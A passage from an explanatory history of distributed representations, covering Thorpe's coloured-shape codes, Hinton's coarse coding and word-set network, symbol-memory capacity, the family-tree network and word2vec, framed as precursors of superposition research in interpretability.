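# Distributed representations, disentanglement and concept-based interpretability as precursors of superposition research

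## Features, neurons and the ways to code them

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, or neurons, and each unit produces one number, its activation, for a given input. Networks learn from examples how to compute activations, so no engineer decides what each one means. The activations must still carry information about meaningful properties of the input, since a trained network can tell dogs from cats or continue a French sentence in French. A property that a network represents is called a feature, and researchers have argued for about forty years about how networks store features.

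In the 1980s, psychologists and computer scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, contrasted local representations, which use one unit for each item, with distributed ones, in which each item is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many items. In the 2010s, machine-learning researchers tried to train networks in which each dimension would follow one property of the data, a goal they called disentanglement. Researchers in concept-based interpretability looked inside trained networks for concepts that people already have words for. The newest term, superposition, means storing more features than a layer has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks. It did not present the idea as new, and linked it to the distributed codes of neuroscience and deep learning. Researchers disagree about how much of the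 problem the older fields had already understood, and the disagreement is hard to follow without shared vocabulary.

### Activations, directions and readouts

If a layer has d units, its activations for one input form a vector of d numbers, which is a point in a d-dimensional space with one axis per unit. We can treat the activations as a whole because, in a plain feedforward network, one layer's vector fully determines everything the later layers compute, as Bau (2024) explains in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*. Any information about the input that the later layers use must therefore be in that vector.

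A direction in this space is a weighted combination of units. The weights (1, 0, 0, ...) give the axis of the first neuron, so "this feature sits in one neuron" is a special case of "this feature lies along a direction". In a linear representation each feature i has a direction wᵢ, and the layer's vector h is the sum of these directions, each scaled by the current value fᵢ of its feature:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + ...

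We can recover a feature by taking the dot product of h with the feature's direction, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose a layer has two units, with "red" along (0.6, 0.8) and "round" along (−0.8, 0.6). An object with redness 2 and roundness 1 gives h = (0.4, 2.2). The dot product with the red direction is 0.24 + 1.76 = 2, and with the round direction it is −0.32 + 1.32 = 1. The dot products recover both values exactly, although neither unit's activation equals either one.

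This works because the two directions are at right angles. If "round" points along (0, 1) instead, the same object gives h = (1.2, 2.6), and the red readout returns 2.8. The extra 0.8 is interference, the false signal that one active feature causes in the readout of another. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) write every linear readout as the sum of a signal term, "cross-talk" from each other feature, and a remainder that the features don't explain. With two features in two dimensions, a different readout can avoid the cross-talk, and weights of (1.67, 0) give redness 2 again. When features outnumber dimensions, no set of linear readouts can avoid cross-talk for every feature.

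The dot product matters because the next layer computes it too. A typical unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations and then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. The next layer can therefore use a feature that lies along a direction in a single step, which is one of the main reasons Elhage and colleagues expect features to be directions.

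### Sixteen objects in four codes

In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe devised an example that shows how much the choice of code matters. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note by a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, revisits it. The task is to represent coloured shapes with units that are either on or off. There are four shapes (circle, square, triangle and cross) and four colours (red, green, black and white), which makes 16 objects.

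Thorpe's local code has 16 units, one for each combination of shape and colour. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in a chapter also titled *Distributed Representations*, call using one computing element per entity the most straightforward scheme. It is also very flexible. A readout for "anything red" puts weight 1 on the four red units and 0 on the rest. A readout for black circles and white triangles, but not black triangles or white circles, puts weight 1 on just the two matching units. Two objects presented at once switch on two units, which identify them unambiguously. The drawback is that every new combination needs another unit.

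The compositional code, which Thorpe called semi-local, has eight units: four for colour and four for shape. A red circle switches on "red" and "circle". Here composition means that the network represents an object by combining independent features. "Anything red" now takes a single unit, and "black circle" takes the black and circle units together with a threshold that only their sum exceeds. The odder request fails. Let b, w, c and t be the readout's weights on black, white, circle and triangle. To accept black circles and white triangles, both b + c and w + t must exceed the threshold. To reject black triangles and white circles, both b + t and w + c must stay below it. But the two accepted sums and the two rejected sums add up to the same total, b + c + w + t, so no weights will do. Showing two objects together also loses information, because a red circle with a green square switches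 on the same four units as a red square with a green circle. (This is the binding problem, which Hinton had already met in his work on coarse coding.)

The dense code needs only four units, since four bits can distinguish 16 objects, one of which is represented by every unit being off. Suppose red circle is 0011 and red square 1100, while green circle is 0101 and green square 1010. The two red patterns add up to 1111 and so do the two green ones, so by the same argument as before no linear readout can separate the red objects from the green ones. Using two bits for colour and two for shape would allow a linear readout of "anything red", but it would also make the code compositional again. Of the 1,820 ways to pick four of the 16 patterns for the red objects, only 88 allow a linear readout. The code also fails when two objects are present at once, because red circle and green circle together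 switch on 0111, which is the pattern for a third object.

Sixteen objects have 65,536 possible subsets. The number of subsets that a linear readout with a threshold can pick out falls steeply as the number of units decreases.

| Code | Units | Units on per object | Sets a linear readout can pick out | Two objects at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | 1 | all 65,536 | yes |
| Compositional | 8 | 2 | 6,902 | yes, but which colour goes with which shape is lost |
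| Dense | 4 | 0 to 4 | 1,882 | no |

Thorpe's fourth code, the semi-distributed one, lies between the last two. Colours and shapes are again separate features, but each is coded by a small pattern over shared units. For example, units A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square. A readout that adds A and B gets 2 for green and 1 for a colour that uses B but not A, so a threshold between 1 and 2 removes the false signal. The readout can fail when several colours appear together. If a second colour uses B and C and a third uses A and C, then green and the second colour together switch on all three units, and the third colour is read as present too. The scheme works as long as features are sparse, meaning that few are active at a time.

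### Two meanings of "distributed"

Olah argues that ordering these codes from local to fully distributed, with fewer units and more overlap at each step, mixes up two separate strategies. The compositional code saves units by using colours and shapes as features instead of whole objects. The dense code keeps the local code's 16 features, one per object, but represents them with four units by letting their patterns overlap. He calls this second strategy superposition. The semi-distributed code uses both strategies.

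The distinction matters because writers on distributed representations have often credited them with two benefits together, generalisation to new cases and room for more features than neurons. On Olah's account, the first comes from composition and the second from superposition. A network that has learned something about red in a compositional code can apply it to a red cross it has never met, because the same unit is on. The dense code does not support this, because the pattern for a red cross need not resemble that of any other red object. Composition and superposition also compete for the same capacity, though less so when features are sparse. Olah presents this as an informal reading and allows that neuroscientists or connectionists may have made the distinction before him. The term "distributed representation" still covers both strategies, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) treats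 superposition as one subtype.

Olah sets aside as trivial a third sense, in which a code with one feature per neuron is rotated so that every neuron responds to several features. The first red-and-round example above was such a code. Both units respond to both properties, but the feature directions are still at right angles, so each can be read out without interference from the other, and rotating back restores one feature per unit. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between feature directions, which a rotation leaves unchanged, and not by how mixed the neurons' responses are.

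### When single neurons are worth looking at

Even if a rotation is trivial, it makes a great practical difference to anyone who inspects neurons one by one, so it matters whether anything ties features to the neurons' axes. Elhage and colleagues say that a representation has a privileged basis when something in the architecture makes the individual units special among all possible directions. Word vectors, lists of numbers that stand for words, have no privileged basis. If you apply any invertible linear transformation to them and its inverse to the weights that follow, the model behaves identically, but every axis has a new meaning. A layer that applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately does have a privileged basis, because that function treats the axes differently from other directions. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) attributes the special status of single neurons entirely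 to the form of such functions.

Elhage and colleagues gave the residual stream, the running vector that each block of a transformer language model reads and adds to, as an example without a privileged basis. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 language models. A single residual-stream unit turned out to be slightly more informative than a random direction, but much less informative than a well-chosen one. One experiment matched each unit of one model to its best-correlated unit in another and measured the correlation on held-out sentences. The average was 0.27, and it fell to 0.25 after a random rotation, which preserves every distance between points. The gap had the same sign in all 12 pairs of models, and similar gaps appeared when the targets were human brain responses or linguistic features. The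 best rotation found beat the models' own axes by a much larger margin. The advantage of the models' own axes over random ones was close to zero before training and grew during it, so most of it is learned. One possible cause is the common training algorithm Adam, which scales the update of each weight separately.

Even with a privileged basis, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) found a neuron resembling Thorpe's example in a model that processes images and text. Neuron 563 of layer 16 responds most strongly to images with squares, circles and the colour pink. Such neurons are common. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 explain the roughly 307,000 neurons of the language model GPT-2, in which a short explanation captured more than half of the variance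 for only 5,203.

Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, while superposition is one possible explanation of it. The essay gives a case where this explanation would be wrong. A small network can approximate the product of two numbers x and y from the squares of x + y and x − y. Its neurons then respond to both x and y and look polysemantic, although the network has only two quantities to store and plenty of room for them. The essay still suggests that superposition causes a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity in real models, which seems a fair guess, though nobody has measured the fraction.

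### Four questions for every case

Each line of research, from Hinton's coarse coding to recent sparse autoencoders, has defined "feature" in its own way. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes anything useful a network might discover that no human has a concept for. The third, which they loosely adopt, counts whatever a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular.

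Researchers may look for a feature in a single unit, a direction, or a whole pattern of activity. Looking at single units makes little sense if the basis is arbitrary, and a new set of axes cannot recover every feature if there are more features than dimensions.

Some methods for finding features need supervision, meaning examples that people have labelled with a concept named in advance. Others work from unlabelled data and instead assume something about the features, for instance that they are sparse or statistically independent, so the quality of their results depends on how well that assumption holds.

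Finally, results differ in the tests they have passed. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim, from weakest to most demanding: some information about the feature is present; a stated type of decoder can read the feature; the method has found the feature's true direction; a reconstruction can replace the original activations without changing the model's behaviour; intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway; and the account predicts cases it was not fitted to. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. For example, a linear readout easily finds "red" in Thorpe's local code, but Olah points out that it would be odd to say this code has a red feature. The most natural test, looking at the inputs that excite a unit most, is weaker still. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and others in which random directions showed coherent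 patterns about as often as trained neurons did.

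## Hinton's coarse coding and word-set network

In 1984 Hinton, then at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote a technical report titled *Distributed Representations*. He argued that a network can store items as overlapping patterns over shared units, and that for many problems this takes fewer units than giving each item its own. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart adapted the report into chapter 3 of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986), a two-volume book aimed mainly at cognitive psychologists. The quotations below come from that chapter.

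Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart saw distributed representations as one way of building the symbolic theories of the time out of neuron-like units, not as a rival to them. These theories included semantic networks, in which each concept is a node with links to related concepts. They expected the brain to have separate modules, for mental images and sentence structures for example, with items sharing units only within a module.

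### The binding problem

In the chapter, a feature is a type of thing, such as a dot, a corner or a line segment, together with the values of its continuous parameters, such as position, orientation and size. Each parameter is one dimension of a feature space, and each feature is a point in that space. A dot on a plane has a two-dimensional feature space, while an oriented edge that ends somewhere in three-dimensional space has a six-dimensional one.

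Suppose n on/off units must represent the position of a dot on a plane. Hinton and colleagues measure the accuracy of a code by the number of different patterns the units go through as the dot moves a standard distance. One simple code gives half of the units to intervals of the x-coordinate and the other half to intervals of the y-coordinate. Its accuracy grows in proportion to n, but two dots at once switch on two x-units and two y-units, and the pattern does not show which x goes with which y. This is the binding problem, which also affected Thorpe's compositional code for coloured shapes.

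The same weakness appears with a single dot. No weights can produce a response to a dot at (x₁, y₁) or (x₂, y₂) but not at (x₁, y₂) or (x₂, y₁), just as no weights could pick out only the black circles and white triangles in Thorpe's code.

One solution is a conjunctive unit, which responds only to a combination of values. Hinton and colleagues illustrate it with a tiny language of three-letter strings that start with w or l, continue with i or e, and end with g or r. Only "wig" and "leg" are words. Units for single letters cannot tell words from non-words, because w, l, i and e each appear in half of the words and half of the non-words. Adding one unit for the pair "wi" and one for the pair "le" is enough, with a threshold that only a pair together with g can reach. The network needs units for the combinations that matter to the task, and there may be fewer of these than whole items. Hinton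 and colleagues admit that it's hard to specify in advance how large the combinations must be.

Binding comes up again when an item has parts. If the pattern for a sentence were the sum of the patterns for its words, it would not show who did what to whom. Hinton proposed first merging each identity with its role, so that "chimpanzee as the one who likes" gets its own pattern, and then adding up the merged patterns. With one group of units for each role, only one such structure fits into the network at a time. Hinton and his coauthors thought this might explain why people seem to handle complex thoughts one after another, even though their brains are massively parallel.

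### Coarse coding

The most direct way to represent the dot with conjunctive units is to divide the plane into small zones that do not overlap and give each zone a unit. This local code solves the binding problem but needs many units. With 400 units, the zones form a 20 by 20 grid, so a dot that crosses the plane goes through only 20 patterns. In general, accuracy is proportional to the square root of the number of units, or to the kth root in k dimensions. A million units in six dimensions would give ten steps along each dimension.

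The code is wasteful because each unit is almost always off. A binary unit that is on 1% of the time conveys about 0.08 bits of information, compared with one bit for a unit that is on half the time. Hinton and colleagues therefore use larger, overlapping zones, so that each dot switches on many units. They call this coarse coding.

To find its accuracy, scatter n circles of radius r at random over the plane, with one unit for each circle. As the dot moves along a straight line, the pattern changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a circle. (It can return to an earlier pattern if the dot enters and leaves a circle without crossing any other edge in between, but this is rare when the circles are dense.) The dot crosses the edge twice for each circle it passes through, and it passes through exactly those circles whose centres lie within a distance r of the line. These centres fill a strip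 of width 2r, so their number is proportional to both n and r:

a ∝ nr

In k dimensions the strip becomes a cylinder around the line. Its length is fixed, and its cross-section has k − 1 dimensions, so its volume grows as r to the power k − 1:

a ∝ n·r^(k−1)

If 400 circles of radius 0.1 cover a square with sides of length 1, a line across the middle passes through about 80 of them, and the pattern of active units changes about 150 times along it, compared with 20 for the local code's grid. For a six-dimensional feature, doubling the radius of the zones multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵ = 32. "The intuitive idea that larger zones lead to sloppier representations is entirely wrong", Hinton and his co-authors write, because the combination of active units is far more specific than any one of them. Neuroscientists often took the large receptive fields of some visual neurons as a step towards ignoring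 an object's position, but on their account the neurons might be encoding that position precisely.

The gain depends on the number of dimensions. Hinton points out in *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* that coarse coding does not help in one dimension, where r^(k−1) equals 1. He also describes a version for the plane that needs no randomness. It uses three overlapping grids whose cells are three times as wide as the fine cells to be distinguished, so that each fine cell corresponds to one combination of three coarse cells. Each coarse grid needs a ninth as many units as a fine grid, so the three together need a third as many.

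Whether coarse coding stores more features than it has units depends on what counts as a feature. The 400 circles cut the square into well over 10,000 regions, and nearly every region has its own pattern of active units. If a dot in a particular place is a feature, as it is for Hinton, the code represents at least 25 times as many features as it has units. If only the dot's coordinates, x and y, count as features, the code spreads two features over 400 units, which is the opposite of superposition.

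### Limits of coarse coding

The most important limit of coarse coding is that features must be sparse. If 100 dots are present at once in the example above, more than 90% of the 400 units are on, and the pattern carries little information about where the dots are. The fine grid would have only about a fifth of its units on. Coarse coding improves accuracy, meaning how precisely the code locates a single dot, but reduces resolution, meaning how close together two dots can be before the code confuses them. As a rule of thumb, Hinton and colleagues suggest circles about as wide as the typical distance between features that are present at the same time. When a local code would already have its units on about half the time, coarse coding can only make the representation worse.

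Another condition for coarse coding to be useful is that the right response to a feature must be roughly the average of the right responses to its neighbours. This is because, if a pattern's effect is the sum of the effects of its active units, two nearby dots will have similar effects, since they share most of their units. The condition nearly always holds for spatial tasks at a fine enough scale, and the scale at which it stops holding limits the size of the circles. Hinton and his co-authors also mention that representations tend to become coarser when they interact, and that units would probably have to inhibit one another to prevent this, but they leave the matter to further research.

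Outside spatial tasks, the shared effects can be useful. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the connections from the units that are active for "chimpanzee". The pattern for "gorilla" shares many of these units, so the network also rates it more likely that gorillas like onions. If it later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections cancel the effect on the units that all apes share. The association with liking onions remains on the units that distinguish chimpanzees from other apes.

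When the items are unrelated, the same spillover does harm, and Hinton and colleagues call it interference. They point out that patterns at right angles to each other would prevent it altogether, but would also remove the automatic generalisation. Later work on superposition treats interference mainly as a cost, so the benefit of overlap is easy to miss. The 1986 account fits Olah's distinction between composition and superposition reasonably well, since the ape example relies on patterns that overlap where the animals are alike.

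Overlap also makes it easier to add new concepts. With a local code, a new concept needs a spare unit that already has the right connections, assuming that an adult brain changes the strengths of its connections but doesn't grow new ones. In a network of a million units, each with random connections to 10,000 others, the chance that at least one unit connects to all six units in a particular set is about one in a million. With a distributed code, slight changes to many existing connections are enough to make a new pattern stable.

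### The word-set calculation

Hinton and colleagues chose the task of mapping short words to their meanings because it should give a distributed code the most trouble. The mapping is arbitrary. "Cat" and "cot" look alike but their meanings have little in common, and knowing what some short words mean does not help anyone guess the meaning of a new one. Such a task should suit a local code, with one unit per word.

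The word-set network has three layers. Units in the bottom layer stand for letters or letter groups in particular positions. Units in the top layer stand for features of meaning, called sememes. Each unit in the middle layer responds to a whole set of words, such as all four-letter words that begin with HE, and sends input to every sememe of every word in its set. When a word appears, it switches on several of these word-set units. The network sets each sememe's threshold just below the number of active word-set units, so a sememe switches on only if all of them support it.

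The correct features always switch on, since the word itself belongs to every active set. A wrong feature can also switch on if every active set happens to contain another word that has it. Let p be the share of words that have a given meaning feature, w the number of words in each set, and u the number of word-set units that a word activates.

1. A set contains w − 1 words besides the right one. The chance that none of them has the wrong feature is (1 − p)^(w−1).
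2. The chance that the set wrongly supports the feature is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^(w−1).
3. The feature switches on only if all u active sets support it, so the chance of a false positive is

f = [1 − (1 − p)^(w−1)]^u

If w = 1, the code is local and f is zero. For larger sets, the formula treats the other words in different sets as independent random draws.

The number of words per word-set unit is w/u, because counting memberships by word or by unit gives the same total. With u = 40 and w = 160, each unit covers four words. Suppose each meaning feature belongs to 1% of words. The chance that a single active unit supports a given wrong feature is then 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁹, or about 80%, so one unit is almost useless as evidence. The chance f that all 40 active units support that feature is only 0.00012. If each meaning feature belongs to 10% of words instead, f is practically 1 and every meaning feature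 switches on for every word.

The chapter tabulates f for many combinations. These are the ones with four words per unit:

| Active units per word (u) | Words per set (w) | f when p = 0.01 | f when p = 0.1 | f when p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.00016 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.000013 | 0.85 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 160 | 0.00012 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.16 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

More overlap between word sets reduces errors only up to a point. When each word activates more units, more of them have to be wrong at once to cause an error. But if the ratio of words to units is fixed, each set also contains more words and becomes less specific. The error probability f is smallest when each active unit has about an even chance of supporting a wrong feature. With four times as many words as units and p = 0.01, this happens near u = 17, where f is about 0.000005. With the same ratio and p =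 0.1, f is at least about 0.27 for every u.

This is superposition in Olah's sense. A layer of 1,000 units can hold 4,000 words with little error because the meaning features are sparse. Compressed sensing, a later theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, relies on a similar condition. The error probability f is small but not zero, and it applies to one feature at a time. If there were 1,000 meaning features in all, about one word in nine would switch on at least one wrong feature with u = 40, compared with about one in 200 with u = 17.

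Hinton and colleagues note that if some connections are missing, the threshold has to be lower. This raises the error rate, perhaps only slightly, and additional word-set units can compensate. Their formula also leaves out two things that would reduce errors, adjusting individual weights where mistakes are common and connecting the meaning units to each other. If the meaning units have learned which combinations of features form real meanings, they can suppress a feature activated by mistake. Hinton and colleagues call this the clean-up effect.

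### The simulation with 20 words

To include both of these mechanisms, Hinton and his colleagues simulated a small network with 30 letter units, 20 word-set units and 30 meaning units. The letter units formed three groups of ten, and each three-letter word switched on one unit per group. They chose each word's meaning at random, switching on each meaning unit with probability 0.2. Every word-set unit connected to all the letter and meaning units, but no letter unit connected directly to a meaning unit. The network learned 20 words by the Boltzmann machine method, and after long training it produced exactly the right meaning 99.9% of the time.

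That figure doesn't show that a network can hold more words than units, because 20 word-set units were enough for a local code to give each of the 20 words its own unit. The result is still better than the formula alone suggests, presumably because of learning and clean-up. With p = 0.2 and one word per unit, f is 0.07 for u = w = 5 and 0.24 for u = w = 10. The simulation shows that a network can learn an overlapping code for an arbitrary mapping and read it reliably, but the case for storing four words per unit rests on the calculation.

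The researchers then removed word-set units one at a time. Each removal typically caused slightly more errors on several words, whereas in a local code it would have wiped out one word completely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed to produce the right meaning 140 times. Some of these errors were one or two missing or extra features, but in 83 cases the output was exactly the meaning of another word. The damage made the input to the meaning units slightly wrong, and the clean-up process settled on a nearby complete meaning. Hinton and colleagues compared this to deep dyslexia, a condition in which people with certain kinds of brain damage may read "peach" as "apricot". The comparison is suggestive, although the simulated meanings were random and had no semantic categories such as fruit.

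These errors would be hard to spot from the output alone, because the meaning of another word looks normal to anyone who doesn't know which word was intended. A pattern with a stray feature would be easier to spot because it matches no word.

In another experiment the researchers added noise to every connection involving a word-set unit, which cut performance from 99.3% to 64.3%. (The starting figure was below 99.9% because the network had less time to settle on an answer.) The network then improved much faster with retraining than it had at the same level of performance during its original training. The researchers left a few words out of the retraining, and the error rate for those words also dropped substantially, although their meanings were unrelated to those of the retrained words. All the weights help to encode the retrained words, so retraining removes some of the noise from every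 weight, which also helps the omitted words. A network with a separate unit for each word would not show this recovery, which the researchers call "a qualitative signature of distributed representations".

### How many symbols fit at once

The word-set network handles one word at a time. Coarse coding allows several features to be present together, but the chapter gives only a rule of thumb for how many. In *Coarse-Coded Symbol Memories and Their Properties*, Rosenfeld and Touretzky (1988) worked out the capacity for a simplified case. Their memory has N on/off units and an alphabet of α symbols, each represented by an arbitrary subset of the units. Storing a symbol switches on all the units in its subset, and a symbol counts as present if all of its units are on.

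As the memory fills up, the patterns of stored symbols may together cover the pattern of a symbol that was never stored, which Rosenfeld and Touretzky call a ghost. In general, the current state of the units isn't enough to tell a ghost from a stored symbol, because the difference lies in the memory's history. The capacity k is the number of symbols the memory can hold before the chance of there being any ghost passes a chosen limit P.

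One way to rule out ghosts is to limit how much the patterns overlap. If every pattern has L units and no two patterns share more than (L − 1)/k of them, then k stored symbols cover at most L − 1 units of any other pattern, and a ghost needs all L. Such patterns are hard to construct, but a search program found them in several minutes for N = 200 and k = 5. The search time grew exponentially as the allowed overlap increased.

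Random patterns are much easier to produce. Suppose that each unit belongs to each pattern with probability s, independently. After k symbols have gone into the memory, a given unit is off with probability (1 − s)^k. For a symbol that nobody stored, the chance that this unit is in its pattern and still off is s(1 − s)^k. The symbol is a ghost if this is true of none of the N units, which has probability [1 − s(1 − s)^k]^N. Multiplying by α gives roughly the chance that any ghost appears. The best choice is s = 1/(k + 1), and for large k this gives

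α ≈ P·e^(0.368N/k)

The other schemes that Rosenfeld and Touretzky analysed have the same form:

| Scheme | Number of symbols (α) | Ghosts |
|---|---|---|
| Limited overlap | less than e^(0.367N/k) | none up to k symbols |
| Random patterns of equal size | about 0.0086·e^(0.468N/k) | 1% chance |
| Random patterns of varying size | about 0.01·e^(0.368N/k) | 1% chance |
| Separate slot for each stored symbol, with a binary code in each | e^(0.347N/k) | none up to k symbols |

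The slot scheme serves as a reference point, since it isn't really a distributed code. For a fixed alphabet, its capacity k, the number of symbols that can be present at once, is proportional to the number of units. For a fixed capacity, the alphabet size α grows exponentially with the number of units. A local code with N units can represent only N symbols, but all N can be present at once. Coarse codes are therefore worth using only when k is much smaller than N and N is much smaller than α.

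Rosenfeld and Touretzky compared the theory with a working system. *A Distributed Connectionist Production System* (Touretzky and Hinton, 1988) describes a network that applied explicit rules to facts in a working memory, built partly to show that coarse coding needs far fewer units than there are possible facts. Each fact was a triple of letters from a 25-letter alphabet, so there were 15,625 possible facts, and the memory had 2,000 units. Each unit had three random sets of six letters and responded to the 216 triples that took one letter from each set, so a fact switched on about 28 units. The formula for random patterns of varying size predicts that the memory can hold 51 facts before the chance of a ghost reaches 1%. Rosenfeld and Touretzky measured 48, using 10,000 trials in which they stored random triples until the first ghost appeared.

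2,000 units could represent nearly eight times as many facts, as long as only about 0.3% of the facts were present at once. This result measures the gain over a local code, which the 20-word simulation could not do.

Sharing also works better in one large pool than in several small ones. For an alphabet of 2,000 symbols and a ghost probability of 0.001, a single memory needed 25 to 50% fewer units than two half-sized memories that split the alphabet at random. But if each half of the alphabet has its own guaranteed capacity, two separate memories need slightly fewer units.

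### Patterns that the designer already knows

All of these results start from a list of items. In the word-set calculation, the designer decides which words each unit responds to. In the simulation, the network learned its own patterns, but the researchers supplied the 20 words and their meanings and could check every output against them. Rosenfeld and Touretzky chose the patterns, and they give a procedure for reshuffling symbols among units so that the patterns overlap less. Testing whether a symbol is present also requires knowing its pattern.

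In his 1984 report, Hinton equated the search for good patterns with the search for the underlying regularities of a domain, but added that "this learning problem is not addressed here", according to a passage that a reader copied into the forum thread *Distributed Representations (1984) by Hinton*. The 1986 chapter refers readers to the part of the book on learning procedures, which include the Boltzmann machine and back-propagation. These procedures let a network find useful patterns for its task, but they do not reveal which features the patterns encode. Neither the chapter nor the capacity analysis contains a method for working that out from the activations. Someone who had recorded the activations of the 2,000 working-memory units but did not have the table of letter sets could not have used either text to discover that the units stood for triples of letters.

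## Learned features in the family-tree network and in word vectors

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on facts about two invented families and then examined what each hidden unit responded to. The network was small enough for a researcher to read its learned features directly from its weights.

### The family-tree network

One family is English and the other Italian, and each has 12 members. The two trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. The network receives a person and one of 12 relationships, such as "Colin" and "aunt", and must name everyone who has that relationship to the person. The trees allow 104 such questions, eight of which have two right answers (Colin has two aunts).

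The input layer has one unit for each of the 24 people and one for each of the 12 relationships. This is a local code, so no two people start out more alike than any other two. The person units feed a group of only six units, and the relationship units feed another six. Both groups feed a central layer of 12 units, followed by a layer of six and an output layer with one unit per person. The network thus represents each person with six numbers, and Hinton did not choose what those numbers mean. He trained it with back-propagation, which adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the output error. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) pointed out that learning is harder with hidden units because the training examples supply the right outputs but not the right states for those units.

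Hinton trained the network 1,500 times on each of 100 of the 104 questions, and it learned to answer all 100 correctly. Only one person unit is on at a time, so the 24 weights into a hidden unit show which people excite it and which inhibit it. To make the weights easier to read, Hinton shrank each one by 0.2% after every update, so only the useful ones stayed large.

Three of the six person units had clear meanings. Unit 1 separated the English from the Italians. Unit 2 encoded a person's generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and unit 6 encoded the branch of the family. The training examples contained only names and relationships, with no labels for these properties. Most of the other units did not depend on nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart had very similar codes, and what the network learned about one tree carried over to the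 other.

None of the six units encoded a person's sex, which surprised Hinton at first. He suggested that the sex of the person in the question doesn't help because the relationship already determines the sex of the answer, since an aunt is always a woman. One of the six relationship units only predicted the sex of the answer. If the relationships had included "spouse", encoding the person's sex would have been useful too. The network learned features that were useful for this particular task rather than a general description of the people.

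Hinton defined a feature by how a unit divides the people in the family trees into two sets. In a good code, these divisions make the regularities of the domain easy to express. He preferred this definition to saying that a unit means "old" because it avoids the question of whether the network understands what "old" means.

To test generalisation, he gave the trained network the four questions he had held back, then repeated the whole procedure from different random weights. The network got all four right in one run and three in the other. Eight trials are very few, but correlations between inputs and outputs could not have produced this result, because the person in each test question had never occurred with the correct answer during training. A method based on such correlations would have favoured the wrong people. In every test case the network also slightly activated the right answer's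 counterpart in the other family, as one would expect if most units ignore nationality.

Each of the three features that Hinton named was represented by a single unit, but the training did not guarantee this. Shrinking the weights is equivalent to penalising the sum of their squares. Two units that each produce half of an effect together incur half the penalty of one unit that produces all of it (0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5), so training sometimes produced pairs of units with nearly the same weights.

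In Olah's terms, this code is a case of composition because it describes a person by combining nationality, generation and branch. These three features fit into six units without overlapping. Whether the code is also superposition depends, as in coarse coding, on what counts as a feature. If each of the 24 people counts as one, the code represents four times as many features as it has units.

Hinton continued to work on the family trees with Paccanaro. Their method, proposed in *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Linear Relational Embedding* (2001), represents each person as a vector and each relationship as a matrix that turns one person's vector into another's. They reported that it generalised better on the family task than any previously published method. Later work on word vectors represented relationships even more simply, as the addition of a fixed vector.

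### From next-word prediction to word2vec

In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues applied the idea of learned codes to ordinary text. Their network predicts the next word from the previous N words. Each word starts as a local code with one unit per word in the vocabulary, and a shared weight matrix converts it into a vector of D numbers, as the family-tree network converted a person into six numbers. Traditional models, which counted short word sequences, treated words as unrelated to one another. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) explains that similar words tend to get similar vectors in Bengio's network, so an adjustment for one word also improves predictions for words like it.

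Training the network took a lot of computation. With ten context words, the layer of word vectors typically has 500 to 2,000 units and the next layer has 500 to 1,000, so the connections between these layers require 250,000 to 2 million multiplications per training word. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, removed the nonlinear hidden layer. They expected the simpler model to represent the data less precisely but to learn from far more text. The result is known as word2vec, after the software they released.

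The better-known of its two versions is called skip-gram. It takes each word w in a text and predicts the words around it. Every word has two vectors, v(w) for its role as the given word and u(w) for its role as a neighbour. The probability of finding the word c near w is

p(c | w) = exp(u(c)·v(w)) / Σₓ exp(u(x)·v(w))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Training adjusts the vectors to maximise the average of log p(c | w) over all neighbouring pairs in the text. Computing the sum for every pair would be far too slow with hundreds of thousands of words, so *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), by Mikolov and other Google researchers, replaced log p(c | w) with a cheaper objective called negative sampling:

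log σ(u(c)·v(w)) + the sum of log σ(−u(n)·v(w)) over k random words n

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term rewards a large dot product for a pair that occurs in the text, and the second rewards small dot products for random pairs. For large datasets, two to five random words per real pair are enough. With these simplifications, a single machine could train on more than 100 billion words in a day.

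### The analogy test

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig noticed that pairs of words with the same relationship differ by roughly the same vector. The difference between "apple" and "apples" is close to the difference between "car" and "cars". They turned this into a test, using vectors from a recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time and feeds its hidden state back into itself. To answer "man is to king as woman is to what?", the method works as follows:

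1. Look up the vectors for man, king and woman, and scale each to length 1.
2. Subtract and add: y = v(king) − v(man) + v(woman).
3. Compare y with the vector of every word in the vocabulary by cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the two lengths.
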